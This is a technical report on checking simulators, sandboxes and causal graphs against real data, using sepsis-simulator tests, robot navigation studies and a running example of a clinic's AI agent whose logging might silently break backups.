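Splitting the records into groups can expose errors that the overall figure hides. On low-load nights the job always ran, so both bounds on the failure rate are 1 per cent. On high-load nights the bounds are 8 and 68 per cent. A simulator that predicted a 5 per cent failure rate on high-load nights would fail this test, even if its overall figure passed.

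Cornish and colleagues extend the bounds to groups that depend on what happens partway through a sequence, such as patients whose blood pressure is still low after an hour of treatment. Nobody knows whether a patient who received a different treatment would have belonged to the group if the doctors had followed the sequence. So they include every patient who met the group's conditions until the doctors departed from the sequence, and assign the best or worst possible outcome to those whose doctors departed from it. They prove that no tighter bounds are possible without further assumptions.

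### Records and "no effect"

The owners most want to know whether an action has any effect, and worst-case bounds cannot show this. The backup failed on 30 of the 300 nights without the job, so if the job had never run, the failure rate would have been between 3 and 73 per cent. Subtracting this range from the corresponding range for running the job every night gives an effect between a 68.5-point reduction in failures and a 31.5-point increase. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range for the average effect is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so these bounds can neither refute nor establish that the average effect is zero, however many nights the owners record.

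They can still show that a simulator is wrong if it claims that the job never changed the result and also predicts the wrong failure rate. If the job never changed the result, the failure rate would be 7.5 per cent with or without it, because 75 of the 1,000 backups failed. A simulator that predicts 2 per cent in both cases must be wrong about something.

A direct comparison misleadingly makes the job appear to protect the backup, which failed on 6.4 per cent of nights with the job and 10 per cent of nights without it. At high load, the only condition under which the agent sometimes skipped the job, the backup failed on 20 per cent of nights with the job and 10 per cent of nights without it.

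### The Pulse study

Cornish and colleagues tested their method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They compared it with hospital records of 11,677 sepsis patients' first four hours in intensive care. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each had five dose levels, giving 25 possible combinations an hour.

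They used 5 per cent of the patients to decide what to test and kept the other 11,094 for the tests. Each test covered one physiological quantity, one sequence of doses and one group of patients, such as women in a certain age range. It checked whether Pulse's average was below the lower bound or above the upper one. They tested the resulting 1,442 hypotheses against 26,115 simulated patients, and corrected for the number of tests so that the chance of even one false rejection was at most 5 per cent.

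They rejected 85 of the hypotheses. The rejections covered nine quantities according to the results tables, although the paper's text gives ten. Blood chloride accounted for 24 and sodium for 21. Pulse's values were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. With Manski's original bounds, which do not divide patients into groups, they rejected 22 of 690 hypotheses. When they replaced Hoeffding's inequality with an approximate method, rejections under their own bounds rose from 85 to 281.

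The starting values may explain part of this. In the tested version, users can set a patient's initial heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, but the program starts most other quantities at default levels. Eight of the nine rejected quantities start at a default, and patients with sepsis may arrive with quite different levels. None of the hypotheses about heart rate or breathing rate failed, but this does not show that Pulse models them correctly.

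The study also tested common treatments more thoroughly than rare ones. Doctors gave no vasopressor in 86 per cent of the recorded hours, and Cornish and colleagues tested only dose sequences that appeared in their 5 per cent sample. A sequence that doctors avoided would probably not have been in the sample.

In two comparisons of bicarbonate levels, judging Pulse by the gap between the simulated and recorded averages would have been misleading. For one sequence of doses, the averages were closer together, but Pulse's value was outside the bounds after the first hour. For the other, the averages were further apart, but Pulse's value stayed within the bounds throughout and may have been right. Comparing whole distributions had the same problem. Two pairs of glucose charts looked almost identical, but Pulse's predictions could be rejected in only one of the two cases. Even a small gap counts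 against a simulator when most patients received the treatment in question, while a large gap may mean nothing if few did.

Cornish and colleagues assume that the real process stays the same between the check and the simulator's use. If the clinic doubles its number of patients after the check, the result may no longer hold, whether the simulator passed or failed.

### Conditions that nobody has tried

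Checking a simulator under one condition says little about another unless there is some reason to expect similar errors. Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, gives this problem a term in an equation. Suppose a simulator's distribution of outcomes is within ε of the real one under both treatment and no treatment, where ε is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. If outcomes range from a to b, the simulator's error in the average effect is at most

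2ε(b − a)

For the clinic, a failed backup counts as 1 and a successful one as 0. If each of the simulator's failure rates is within 1 percentage point of the true rate, its estimate of the job's effect is off by at most 2 percentage points.

The owners can measure ε only where they have data. For a condition they haven't checked, Laudy adds an extrapolation penalty δ, which makes the bound

(ε₁ + δ₁)(b − a) + (ε₀ + δ₀)(b − a)

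where 1 stands for treatment and 0 for no treatment. Nobody can measure δ directly. As Laudy acknowledges, a simulator could predict every observed outcome perfectly and still be arbitrarily wrong about what would have happened otherwise. The sandbox without the shared disk might match ordinary nights exactly, with ε₀ = 0, while δ₁ for a month of detailed logging could approach 100 points.

Laudy expects δ to be small when the conditions are similar, such as two doses of the same drug, and large when they involve different mechanisms. That is reasonable, but detailed logging looks like a small change to anyone who doesn't know about the disk. The suggested checks are to compare the simulator's errors under each condition, to give it two conditions known to have the same result, and to compare its estimated effect with a randomised trial's. If the agent has never used detailed logging, only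 the trial would reveal the missing disk.

Laudy also presents ε as a quantity that one can measure instead of assuming, which is true after a randomised trial. Ordinary records, however, show the outcomes under each condition only for cases in which someone chose that condition, so a correct twin can appear to have a large ε, as in the braking example.

Even a perfect trial cannot test some claims about individual cases. One simulator might predict that the clean-up job never changes the result of a backup, while another predicts that it causes a failure on 5 per cent of nights and prevents one on a different 5 per cent. If both predict that 10 per cent of backups fail whether or not the job runs, a trial that only counts failures cannot distinguish between them, because each real night happens only once. In Laudy's example, two simulators agree on the distribution of outcomes with and without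 a treatment, but one implies that 87 per cent of people benefit and the other 61 per cent. Simulating the same night with and without the job gives a definite answer about that night, but real failure counts cannot be used to check how the simulator matched the two runs. To find an effect that cancels out, the owners would have to record something that distinguishes the nights when the job causes a failure from the nights when it prevents one.

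### When the real system drifts

A simulator can also be right at first and become wrong later. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) considers an operator who uses a simulator to decide what each of many similar units, such as shops, should do. The simulator is exact for the historical period, but afterwards a hidden variable, such as customer demand, begins to drift. This fault is milder than a missing causal arrow because the mechanisms stay the same, but it can still go undetected in ordinary data.

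The operator can choose among four strategies:

- Follow the simulator's recommendations and never recalibrate it.
- Recalibrate it regularly, using only on-policy data. Parikh and colleagues call this passive adaptation.
- Explore, by trying other actions on any unit at any time, with no limit on the cost.
- Run experiments, by assigning other actions at random to a sample of units for a fixed period, within a budget.

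Passive adaptation can miss a change entirely. A shop owner who orders 20 sandwiches and sells them all doesn't learn whether 30 would have sold. When drift affects only actions that nobody takes, a model that estimates each action separately keeps its old estimates for them, however often the operator recalibrates it. Parikh and colleagues construct an example in which an action nobody takes becomes steadily better than the one everybody takes, and the loss from not switching grows with the square of the time available.

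The same thing can happen in the other direction for a protected quantity. Perhaps the clinic's shared disk was nearly empty when the owners first tested detailed logging, and two weeks of it did no harm. Patient records have since filled most of the disk. If the agent hasn't used detailed logging since then, the backup results may look unchanged, and an estimate based on them will still make detailed logging look safe.

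On-policy data can reveal such a change if the hidden variable also affects the results of the actions people do take. In Parikh and colleagues' model, demand is low, medium or high, and the operator wants to know how often each occurs. If sales under the usual orders differ at each level, they may be enough to work this out and then predict the result of an order that nobody has placed. But a small order sells out at both medium and high demand, so its sales can't be used to tell the two apart. The clinic has an easier task, because anyone who knows that free disk space matters can check it without running a risky job.

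### The price of finding out

Suppose two possible worlds differ only in what happens after a particular action. Until the operator takes that action, both worlds produce the same data. Parikh and colleagues use this to limit how well any detector, meaning any rule for deciding from the data whether a change has occurred, can perform. Its chance of a correct alarm minus its chance of a false alarm cannot exceed the chance that the operator tries the action at least once when nothing has changed.

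If each try costs at least p_min when nothing has changed, then a detector with false-alarm rate α and miss rate ϑ has an expected cost of at least

p_min (1 − α − ϑ)

With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 10 per cent miss rate, this minimum is 0.85 p_min. Noisy outcomes would require many more tries. A detector that never tries the action raises the alarm equally often whether or not the world has changed.

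Parikh and colleagues also work out when a trial is worth running. If the simulator is still right, no strategy can do better than following it. A trial can help when on-policy data leave the best action undetermined, or when the system keeps changing faster than passive adaptation can follow.

They compared the strategies on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days. An operator chose one of six order sizes for each machine while demand shifted in some or all of nine zones. When unsold stock stayed saleable for several more days, mistakes cost little and extra data hardly helped, with no strategy improving on the original simulator's recommendations by more than about 3 per cent. When mistakes were expensive but only two zones changed, passive adaptation did best. If the shift was hidden, it gained 12 to 18 per cent at all but the slowest speed of change. The table covers the case in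 which mistakes were expensive. Its first column of results gives medians over five speeds of change for a shift that reached every zone and was hidden in the two most affected.

| Strategy | Gain over never recalibrating, after a broad hidden shift | Result when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Passive adaptation | 51% | – |
| Experiments within a budget | 72% | Usually about 2% worse than passive adaptation |
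| Exploration that favours uncertain actions | 35% | 16–30% worse than never recalibrating |
| Exploration that acts on randomly drawn estimates | 50% | 87–96% worse than never recalibrating |

The experimental strategies came first in 16 of the 25 versions of the broad, expensive shift, and random exploration came first in eight, mostly when change was slow. In a smaller fleet, the advantage of experiments over passive adaptation fell to 2 per cent when demand shifted back every 256 days. The simulator was also poor at choosing which experiments to run. In the worlds with a broad hidden shift, picking at random from the same list of trials did about as well. The simulator was more useful for deciding whether to run a trial and for estimating its cost. All of these results come from a simulation, with no real machines.

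Experiments also produce data that are easier to interpret than an exploring agent's. Their random assignment is fixed in advance, so a simple average of the results estimates what the action does in the sample. An exploring agent changes its choices as it learns, and if it tries an action more often on units that have recently done well, the average will make the action look better than it is. An analyst can correct for this if the agent recorded the probability of each choice and always had some chance of choosing the action.

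### A budget that the simulator calculates

The budget in these experiments limits the simulated loss. Before each trial, the operator runs the current simulator with and without the trial and counts the difference in profit as the trial's cost. Parikh and colleagues prove that the expected real loss can exceed the budget by at most an amount proportional to the number of tested units and to the simulator's errors. This guarantee is useful for a vending machine company with a fairly good simulator.

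Limiting a trial's simulated effect on a protected quantity gives almost no protection against the errors that matter most. In the clinic's sandbox, detailed logging has no effect on the backup, so a month-long trial would meet any limit. The trial appears harmless because of the same error it would need to detect.

The owners need a limit that doesn't depend on the copy. For example, they could cap the number of trial nights or keep a spare backup on another machine. A company with hundreds of similar servers could also run the trial on one whose data it could lose without serious harm. Profits from one vending machine can offset losses at another, but successful backups at other clinics don't restore one clinic's lost patient records.

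### Ruling out actions before any real trial

Data from simulators and sandboxes can reduce the number of actions an agent has to try in the real system. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and tries to maximize its total reward. The agent also has data from other environments and a selection diagram. When the diagram doesn't allow an exact transport formula, their method can often still calculate lower and upper bounds on an action's average reward. The agent then drops, without a trial, every action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound.

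The paper's first test had four actions and rewards from 0 to 1. This report adds the last column of the table for readers who need an average reward of at least 0.8.

| Action | Bounds on average reward | Agent seeking the most reward | Someone who needs at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0.17 to 1 | Keeps it | Rejects it |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0.30 to 0.79 | Drops it | Rejects it |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0.83 to 1 | Keeps it | Accepts it |
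| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.29 to 0.80 | Drops it | Rejects it |

Over 50,000 rounds, the agent with these bounds lost an average of 48 units of reward compared with always choosing the best action. An agent that used the causal graph but had no data from elsewhere lost 130. In two other tests, the agent with bounds lost 39 and 55 per cent as much as the agent without outside data. The tests used small artificial environments with yes-or-no variables.

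The decision to try the first action changes when the reward is a quantity that must be protected. An agent seeking reward has good reason to try the action, because it might be as good as any other. But if the reward is the chance of a completed backup, the action might fail 83 per cent of the time, and a careful owner would reject it until better evidence came along. The equations that Park and Lee used to generate the rewards show that the action was perfect in the test, so the owner would have given up a harmless action.

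The bounds depend on the graph. Park and Lee explain that adding an unnecessary arrow or selection node widens the bounds but keeps them correct, while leaving out a real one can make them wrong. They give the example of someone who is unsure whether a hidden common cause affects both an action and its outcome. If the graph leaves out the common cause, the estimated failure rate with the clean-up job is the recorded 6.4 per cent. If the graph includes it, the estimate is an interval from 4.5 to 34.5 per cent, the same as Manski's. The true rate at the clinic is 10.5 per cent, so the interval is correct and the simpler graph's estimate is too low.

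### Testing everything except the last link

The owners can learn more from the real servers if the trial affects everything except the backup. To test the first two links in the path log detail → log size → free space → backup completes, they could send the backups to a separate disk for a week, switch on detailed logging and measure the free space on the shared disk each morning. The separate disk blocks the third link, so a full shared disk can't stop the backups.

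This is safer and more informative than watching for failed backups. If the owners ran 20 nights with detailed logging and every backup completed, the failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. Free space, by contrast, can be measured every day. If the shared disk starts with 400 gigabytes free and loses 30 a night, five nights are enough to predict that it will be full about two weeks after the start.

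The results can also correct the influence graph. The owners should make the same change in the sandbox and measure as many variables as they can in both systems, including ones that the sandbox's graph does not connect to logging. Free space on the backup's disk would fall at the clinic but not in the sandbox, which would show that the sandbox's graph is missing an arrow from logging to disk space. The owners could find this even if they had not suspected the disk, as long as they measured its free space.

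Finding no effect is also more informative on the real system than in the sandbox. If detailed logging doesn't change the size of the logs on the real servers, it cannot harm the backup by making them larger, even if larger logs would harm it. The owners could then rule out that path without relying on the sandbox, at least for the conditions they tested.

If the first links do respond, the owners can measure the last link in a sandbox with a small disk and combine the two results with the formula for an intermediate variable. Park and Lee work through a similar calculation for an effect that can't be found from either of two environments alone. One environment shows how an intermediate variable responds to the action, and the other shows how the outcome responds when experimenters set both the action and that variable. Laudy also suggests checking a simulator separately on each link of a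 causal path, but warns that for some kinds of causal claim, the whole can be wrong even if every link is correct. At the clinic, the combination would also fail if something hidden affected both free space and the backup.

Blocking the last link can also change what the owners are trying to measure. Suppose the backup needs 100 gigabytes of working space on the shared disk. While the backups go elsewhere, nothing goes wrong when free space falls below 100 gigabytes, so the owners might think they have 13 nights before trouble starts when they really have 10. They can correct for this only if they know how much space the backup needs.

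A separate disk protects the backup only from a shortage of space. The logging and backup programs still share memory, processors and a network, and the trial could cause a failure through any of them. The owners should therefore store an extra copy of the patient records on a machine that the trial cannot reach before they begin.

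## Keeping the graph and refitting it with real data

Testing each causal link on the real system takes planning, and buyers usually expect a robot to work on the day it arrives. Robotics researchers often use a quicker method, in which they learn the links of the causal graph in a simulator, keep them fixed, and use a little real data to re-estimate how each variable depends on its direct causes.

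When each variable takes only a few values, re-estimating means counting. For each combination of a variable's direct causes,

P(x | causes) ≈ N(x and causes) / N(causes)

where N is the number of real observations that match. Suppose the frozen graph has an arrow from load to backup, and the clinic's backup failed on 10 of 100 real nights with high load. The new failure rate at high load is 10 per cent, whatever it was in the sandbox.

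Refitting needs much less data than learning the arrows again, because the frozen graph shows which variables each calculation can leave out. The owners need only two failure rates if the backup depends just on whether load is low or high, but 1,024 if it might depend on any combination of ten on/off variables. Even a small table of rates can have gaps, and the missing combinations are likely to involve actions that the operator avoids. For those, the owners have to keep the sandbox's figure or go without one.

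The counts give the effect of setting a cause only if there is no hidden confounder. There was none in an early study of software, *Transfer Learning for Performance Modeling of Configurable Systems* (Javidian, Jamshidi and Valtorta, 2019), which compared four programs, including a database and a video encoder, across 65 changes of hardware, workload or version. When two environments had the same causal graph, the researchers could work out a setting's effect in the second from ordinary measurements made there, without any numbers from the first. Researchers had chosen which settings to measure, so no hidden factor linked the settings to performance. At the clinic, the agent chooses its own actions, often in response to the state of the servers, so this condition may not hold.

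### Errors that refitting can and cannot repair

Suppose the sandbox has so little memory that rebuilding the search index makes the backup fail, while the real servers have plenty. The frozen graph contains an arrow from index rebuild to backup. When the owners refit it with real data, they find that the backup fails on 2 per cent of nights, whether or not the index is rebuilt. The arrow stays in the graph but no longer changes any prediction.

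A missing arrow doesn't get corrected in this way. The sandbox's graph has no path from logging to the backup, so the owners calculate a single failure rate for all nights. Say they have records of 200 real nights:

| | Nights | Failed backups | Actual failure rate | Rate in the refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed logging | 50 | 10 | 20% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary logging | 150 | 3 | 2% | 6.5% |

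The refitted model correctly predicts 13 failures in total, but it still predicts that logging makes no difference. If nothing confounds these figures and the agent switches on detailed logging every night, the owners will expect failures on 6.5 per cent of nights but get them on 20 per cent.

Refitting therefore corrects arrows that exist only in the copy, which mostly make people too cautious, but it doesn't add missing arrows that could reveal harm. It can make a missing arrow harder to notice, because the refitted model's overall failure rate matches the real one.

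The owners could have caught this error with the same 200 nights. A graph with no path between logging and the backup, and no common cause of the two, implies that they are independent. If they were, the chance of at least 10 of the 13 failures falling on the 50 nights with detailed logging would be less than 1 in 10,000. Checking the independencies implied by the frozen graph before refitting needs no new data, but it works only for actions that vary in the real data. For example, if the agent has never used detailed logging, the first row of the table is empty and there is nothing to compare.

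### A robot at a poster session

Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, used a frozen graph to steer a real robot through groups of people at a mock conference, with a poster session in a corridor and a buffet in a larger area. They first ran the robot in a simulator for one hour per scenario, using an ordinary shortest-path planner. An algorithm then learned a graph from the combined records. The graph had six variables: the time slot, the robot's location, unexpected obstacles such as a bag on the floor, the density of people, the robot's speed and its battery use.

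In the learned graph, time and location affect how crowded a place is. Crowds and obstacles slow the robot down, and its speed affects its battery use. This matched the researchers' expectations. They had also chosen an algorithm that treats time, location and obstacles as outside influences that the robot can't affect.

They then froze the arrows and recorded two minutes of real data per scenario, with 20 volunteers moving around the robot. From this they recalculated the probability tables. They estimate that starting again in the real world would have taken two hours of recording and six minutes of computation. Two recordings of two minutes save about 97 per cent of that time. (The paper gives 98.4 per cent, which counts only one of the recordings.)

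The robot plans its route on a map of waypoints. The cost of moving from waypoint u to waypoint v is

cost = distance + 10 × expected crowd density at v + 5 × expected battery use

and the planner picks the route with the lowest total. In simulation, Castri and colleagues ran 200 journeys per method in each scenario, and the causal planner completed more of them than either of two standard planners. This was also true in a simulated airport that the graph's training data did not include, after two minutes of recording there.

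In the real building, they compared the causal planner with one that took the shortest path:

| Place | Planner | Waypoints reached | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster corridor | Shortest path | 3 of 9 | 15.26 m of 21.47 m, then gave up |
| Poster corridor | Causal | 10 of 10 | 36.79 m |
| Buffet | Shortest path | 2 of 6 | 6.29 m of 19.18 m, then gave up |
| Buffet | Causal | 9 of 9 | 30.58 m |

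The waypoints are stages of one journey, so a robot that gets stuck at the fourth also misses the rest, and counting each waypoint separately overstates the evidence. The paper gives one distance for each planner in each place, so the comparison seems to rest on four journeys. The researchers leave a larger evaluation to future work.

It is also unclear how much the graph contributed. Unlike the shortest-path planner, the causal planner had a forecast of where people would be. Nothing in the graph affects the time, so setting the time is the same as observing it, and the crowd forecast is just the average for that place and time. A planner with a table of these averages would probably have taken much the same detours.

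The graph matters more for the battery. A robot often goes slowly because it has met an obstacle, and getting round an obstacle uses extra power. Simply comparing slow and fast runs would therefore partly measure the effect of the obstacles. The researchers instead calculate

P(battery use | do(speed)) = Σ P(battery use | speed, obstacles) P(obstacles)

which gives obstacles their usual frequency at every speed. In simulation, this predicted battery use more accurately than the ordinary comparison at all five obstacle rates they tried. But the real journeys were so short that they used almost no power, so they didn't test the arrows into battery use.

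The researchers also did not test whether any arrows were missing. They assumed that the real environment had the same graph as the simulator, and did not relearn it from real data. They acknowledge that an unmodelled factor such as battery temperature, or people deliberately blocking the robot, would require new arrows.

The graph may be missing an arrow from the robot to the crowd, since people may step aside for a robot or gather round to look at it. In the corridor, the researchers asked participants to stand in nearly still queues facing the walls. This was a reasonable way to imitate a poster session, but it left little chance to see whether the robot changes where people stand. The missing arrow would matter most if the protected quantity were people's free movement through the corridor.

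### Learning the graph in both places

The case for keeping the graph's arrows fixed relies partly on an earlier experiment that learned a graph in both simulation and the real world. In *Experimental Evaluation of ROS-Causal in Real-World Human-Robot Spatial Interaction Scenarios*, Castri, Beraldo and colleagues (2024) studied one person walking between targets while a robot crossed their path. They used ROS-Causal, software that collects a robot's sensor data and learns a causal graph from it on board. The graph had three variables: the person's speed, their distance from the target and the risk of a collision.

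The researchers expected the graph to have four arrows, from speed to distance and collision risk, and from distance and collision risk back to speed a moment later. They found all four in the simulator, and again in a laboratory where 15 people each walked around the robot for about five minutes. The published laboratory graph comes from one participant. The researchers compared the other participants' graphs with the simulated graph by counting the arrows that differed.

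Three variables allow only six arrows from one variable to another, and four were already expected, so the experiment could have revealed at most two new ones. A participant also steered the simulated person with a keyboard, so some of the agreement between the two graphs may come from having a human decide when to slow down in both.

Agreement also depended on the length of the recording. The researchers report that 90 to 210 seconds gave the right graph, while shorter recordings contained too little information and longer ones led to errors, which they attribute to overfitting (fitting noise as if it were a pattern). That explanation may be correct, but "right" here meant matching the simulated graph. If people reacted differently to the robot as they got used to it, the graph from a longer recording could also differ from the simulated one because the simulation was incomplete. Choosing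 the recording length that gives the best match would then hide the difference. The 2026 study cites this experiment to support its two-minute recordings.

With more variables, researchers have found graphs that overlap but are not identical. *CAMEO* (Iqbal, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measured the speed of an image-recognition program on two small computers, under 2,000 random configurations of 28 settings on each. The causal graphs for the two computers shared most of their arrows, but each had some that the other lacked.

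They also found a correlation that reversed between two computers. When the processor completed more instructions per cycle, the program took longer on the first computer but less time on the second. But a setting that makes the operating system move data out of memory more readily slowed the program on both. The first computer had a quarter as much memory as the second, which changed how that setting and another one affected the instruction count. This supports using causes instead of correlations to predict performance on a new computer. In their test, a model based on causes had prediction errors of about 11 per cent on new computers, compared with 22 to 28 per cent for standard models.

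Iqbal and colleagues let part of the graph change. They argue that few arrows are new on the second computer, so a small number of measurements there is enough to find them. This is plausible when someone can try random settings on that computer, which the clinic's owners can't do.

### Carrying over only a list of settings

*CURE* (Hossen, Kharade and colleagues, 2024), a later method for robots, transfers even less. It tunes the many settings that control how a robot navigates, such as how often it updates its plan. Copying the best settings from a simulator to a real Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot, didn't work, because energy use rose by a factor of 2.57.

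CURE therefore takes only a list of influential settings from the simulator. It runs 1,000 simulated missions with random settings, learns a causal graph from the results, and estimates each setting's average effect on outcomes such as energy use:

average effect = (1/N) Σ (E[y | do(X = xⱼ)] − E[y | do(X = a)])

Here y is the outcome, a is the setting's default value and x₁ to x_N are the values tried. CURE keeps the settings with the largest effects and searches for their best values in trials on the real robot. As with CREST, the simulator determines only which variables to use.

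The researchers compared this with a standard optimiser that searched all the settings. The goal in both cases was to reduce energy use and the error in the robot's final position. They measured success by hypervolume, which is larger when a method finds better combinations of the two, and by what they call efficiency, which is higher when a method completes more missions in the same number of trials.

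| What changed | Hypervolume compared with searching all settings | Efficiency compared with searching all settings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Turtlebot 3 to real Turtlebot 3 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Simulated Husky, a different robot, to real Turtlebot 3 | 2 times | 4.6 times |

The list of important settings was useful even for a different robot, where the simulator's best values had failed. This is good evidence that knowing which settings matter carries over better than knowing their best values.

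Hossen and colleagues warn that a setting's effect on a real robot may differ from its effect in simulation, or even be the opposite. CURE can handle a reversed effect because it measures the effect again on the real robot. As in the work on computers, the graphs for the simulated Husky and the Turtlebot shared some arrows, but each also had arrows the other lacked, so the researchers advise against reusing the whole graph without looking for new arrows.

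Using the same list to protect something would be much riskier. When CURE wrongly drops a setting, it doesn't try other values of that setting, so the robot may perform a little worse. But if the clinic's owners wrongly decide that an action is irrelevant to the backup, they let the agent use it freely, and the agent could damage the backup.

Averaging also lets a setting's good and bad effects cancel out, as the clean-up job's effects did across nights in the sandbox. To protect the backup, the owners would have to rank the settings by the worst effect each one has at any value.

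### Simulated effects as training data

In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) transfer causal knowledge without an explicit graph. They wanted a neural network to predict where a pedestrian will walk next from the movements of everyone nearby. Because the same walk can be repeated with one person missing only in simulation, they removed each simulated neighbour in turn. They defined a neighbour's causal effect as the average distance between the pedestrian's paths with and without that neighbour.

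Inside the network, a list of numbers represents each scene. Let dᵢ be the distance between the lists for the full scene and for the scene without neighbour i. If neighbour j has a larger effect than neighbour i, removing j should change the list more. Training therefore penalises the network by

L_ranking = max(0, dᵢ − dⱼ + m)

The penalty is zero once dⱼ exceeds dᵢ by at least the margin m. The network learns from real and simulated scenes together, with the total loss

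L = L_prediction(real) + α L_causal(simulated)

where α sets how much the simulated effects count. Real scenes teach the network how people walk, and simulated ones teach it which neighbours matter.

On real recordings of pedestrians, the method was more accurate than the standard network with a quarter of the real data, and more accurate than every alternative tested with half the data. On recordings of basketball players, it reduced the average error from 56.2 to 54.4 centimetres, or about 3 per cent. Mixing simulated and real paths gave an error of 56.7 centimetres, slightly worse than using no simulation.

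These results measure how accurately the network predicts where people went. They can't show whether it has learned the right causal effects in real crowds, because nobody knows what a real pedestrian would have done if a neighbour had been absent. Better predictions are some evidence that the simulated effects resemble real ones, though the extra training task could also have improved accuracy in other ways.

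Their simulations also show how a finding of "no effect" can be wrong. Removing certain neighbours one at a time left the pedestrian's path almost unchanged, so the researchers labelled them non-causal. But removing more than two of them together often changed the path. A network trained on single removals learns nothing about such joint effects. Similarly, the clinic's backup broke only when the log compression and the index rebuild ran together.

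Existing networks also tended to underestimate effects, especially when one person influenced the pedestrian only by making somebody else move. Harm to a protected quantity may be indirect in the same way, passing through variables that nobody thinks of as connected to it.

### Freezing the wrong part

These robot studies each had a single simulator, with an unknown amount of error. *Leveraging a Simulator for Learning Causal Representations from Post-Treatment Covariates for CATE* (Nagalapatti, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tests how much such error matters, using artificial "real" data and simulators that differ from it by chosen amounts.

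The problem was to estimate a treatment's effect on each individual when measurements are taken only after the treatment. For example, a doctor may know a patient's blood sugar only after a drug has changed it, and have to infer the patient's underlying condition from that. A simulator can produce the same patient with and without the drug, and a program can learn from such pairs to infer the underlying condition from the measurements.

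One of their methods learns this translation in the simulator, freezes it, and fits the outcomes to real data. The method keeps a translation rather than a graph, but it likewise takes the fixed part from the simulator and the rest from real data. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated effect in tests where the drug changed the measurements only slightly and its simulated effect was close to the real one.

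| Method | Simulator's translation nearly right | Simulator's translation badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the translation, refit outcomes on real data | 1.19 | 15.75 |
| Use only real data | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Use only the simulator | 0.63 | 2.14 |
| SimPONet, their own method | 0.54 | 1.85 |

Compared with using real data alone, freezing and refitting halved the error when the simulator was good but made it more than six times as large when the simulator was bad. It also did much worse than using the bad simulator with no real data, because the refitted outcomes no longer matched the translation they depended on.

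In both columns, the frozen model fitted outcomes under the treatments people received with no error. All its errors were in its estimates for the treatment each person had not received. A check against real outcomes would therefore have given a perfect score whether the model's effect estimates were good or terrible.

SimPONet's training penalises errors in predicting real outcomes, as well as departures from the simulator's translation and from the simulated treatment effects. If the frozen version predicts real outcomes noticeably worse than a model trained only on real data, SimPONet cuts the weight on the simulator's translation from 1 to 0.0001. In the tests above, both models fitted real outcomes perfectly, so this check could not detect the bad simulator. SimPONet avoided the very large error there because it could adjust the translation and also used the simulated effects, which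 happened to be nearly right.

Nagalapatti and colleagues also prove an upper limit on their method's error. Training can reduce some of its terms, but not these two:

12 d(τ, τˢ) + 12K² d(f, fˢ)

The first distance is between the real and simulated treatment effects, and the second is between the real and simulated translations. K limits how quickly the effect can change from one individual to another. More real data changes neither term, so the simulator's accuracy limits the guarantee.

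### What a completed task shows about the arrows

Researchers who keep a graph fixed usually judge it by whether the robot then completes its task. In *The Role of Real-World Data in Evaluating Causal Bayesian Networks*, Liang, Diehl and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the network directly on real data. They say simulation-trained causal networks lack real datasets for this, and propose guidelines for collecting them that apply to different robots and tasks. In their example, they recorded 100 trials of a real robot stacking two cubes and used them to test a network trained in simulation. Its accuracy was 10 per cent lower than in simulation.

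Comparing the network's predictions with what happened, including when the robot fails, is more informative than a few successful journeys. But a fall in accuracy doesn't identify its cause, which could be a wrong probability or a missing arrow. And 100 trials can easily miss an effect that appears less than 3 per cent of the time.

A success supports a claim about the graph only if success would have been less likely had the claim been false. In terms of odds,

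odds after the success = odds before × P(success | claim true) / P(success | claim false)

The robot at the poster session relied on the arrow from location to crowd density. If crowding had not depended on location, its long detours would probably have led it into people as often as the direct route did. Reaching all ten waypoints is therefore decent evidence for that arrow, even with few runs. But the robot would probably still have reached all ten if it also affected how people moved. The likelihood ratio for the claim that the robot does not affect the crowd is therefore close to 1, so the success hardly changes the odds of that claim.

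Similarly, if the clinic's agent uses the frozen graph for a year with detailed logging turned off and every backup completes, the owners have good reason to trust what it has been doing, but they still have no evidence that detailed logging is safe.

The owners could also avoid deciding for certain which arrows exist. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (Murillo-González, Xu and Liu, 2025) gives every possible arrow a probability. In its model of a robot's movement, arrows run only from the current state and commands to the next state, so a robot with three state variables and two commands has 15 possible arrows. The planner draws a new set of arrows at random each time it predicts a step, so the action it chooses has to work reasonably well across many graphs.

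They keep each arrow's probability between a small minimum ρ and 1 − ρ, so that no arrow is ever ruled out completely, and found that this improved performance. In their tests in simulation and on real robots, the resulting models performed better with missing or noisy sensor data than models that ignored causal structure.

The probabilities are rough because they come from a measure of how much each input contributes to a neural network's predictions, which Murillo-González and colleagues acknowledge was not designed to test causation. An action that never varies in the data will again look irrelevant, so its arrow may get the minimum probability, which somebody chose rather than estimated from the data. The method also covers only the variables on the list.

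Still, giving an arrow a small probability is more useful to the clinic's owners than leaving it out. Suppose they keep a 5 per cent chance that detailed logging affects the backup, and think that if it does, 60 per cent of backups will fail once the disk is full. A planner that averages over graphs would treat this as a 3 per cent failure rate, and might accept it in exchange for better logs. The owners should instead see a 1-in-20 chance of losing most of their backups, which is enough to justify measuring free space for five nights while the backups go to a separate disk.

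## Sandboxes and emulated tools for AI agents

An AI agent acts on software by sending commands, calling tools and clicking on screens, and it receives only replies. A test copy therefore only has to supply replies, even if nothing behind them works like the real system. The clinic's owners could try detailed logging on isolated real software, on a system where small substitute programs answer for some services, on tools whose replies a language model makes up, or on a model trained to predict the next screen. Any of the four might report that the backup completed, but the evidence behind that report would be very different in each case.

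### Where the replies come from

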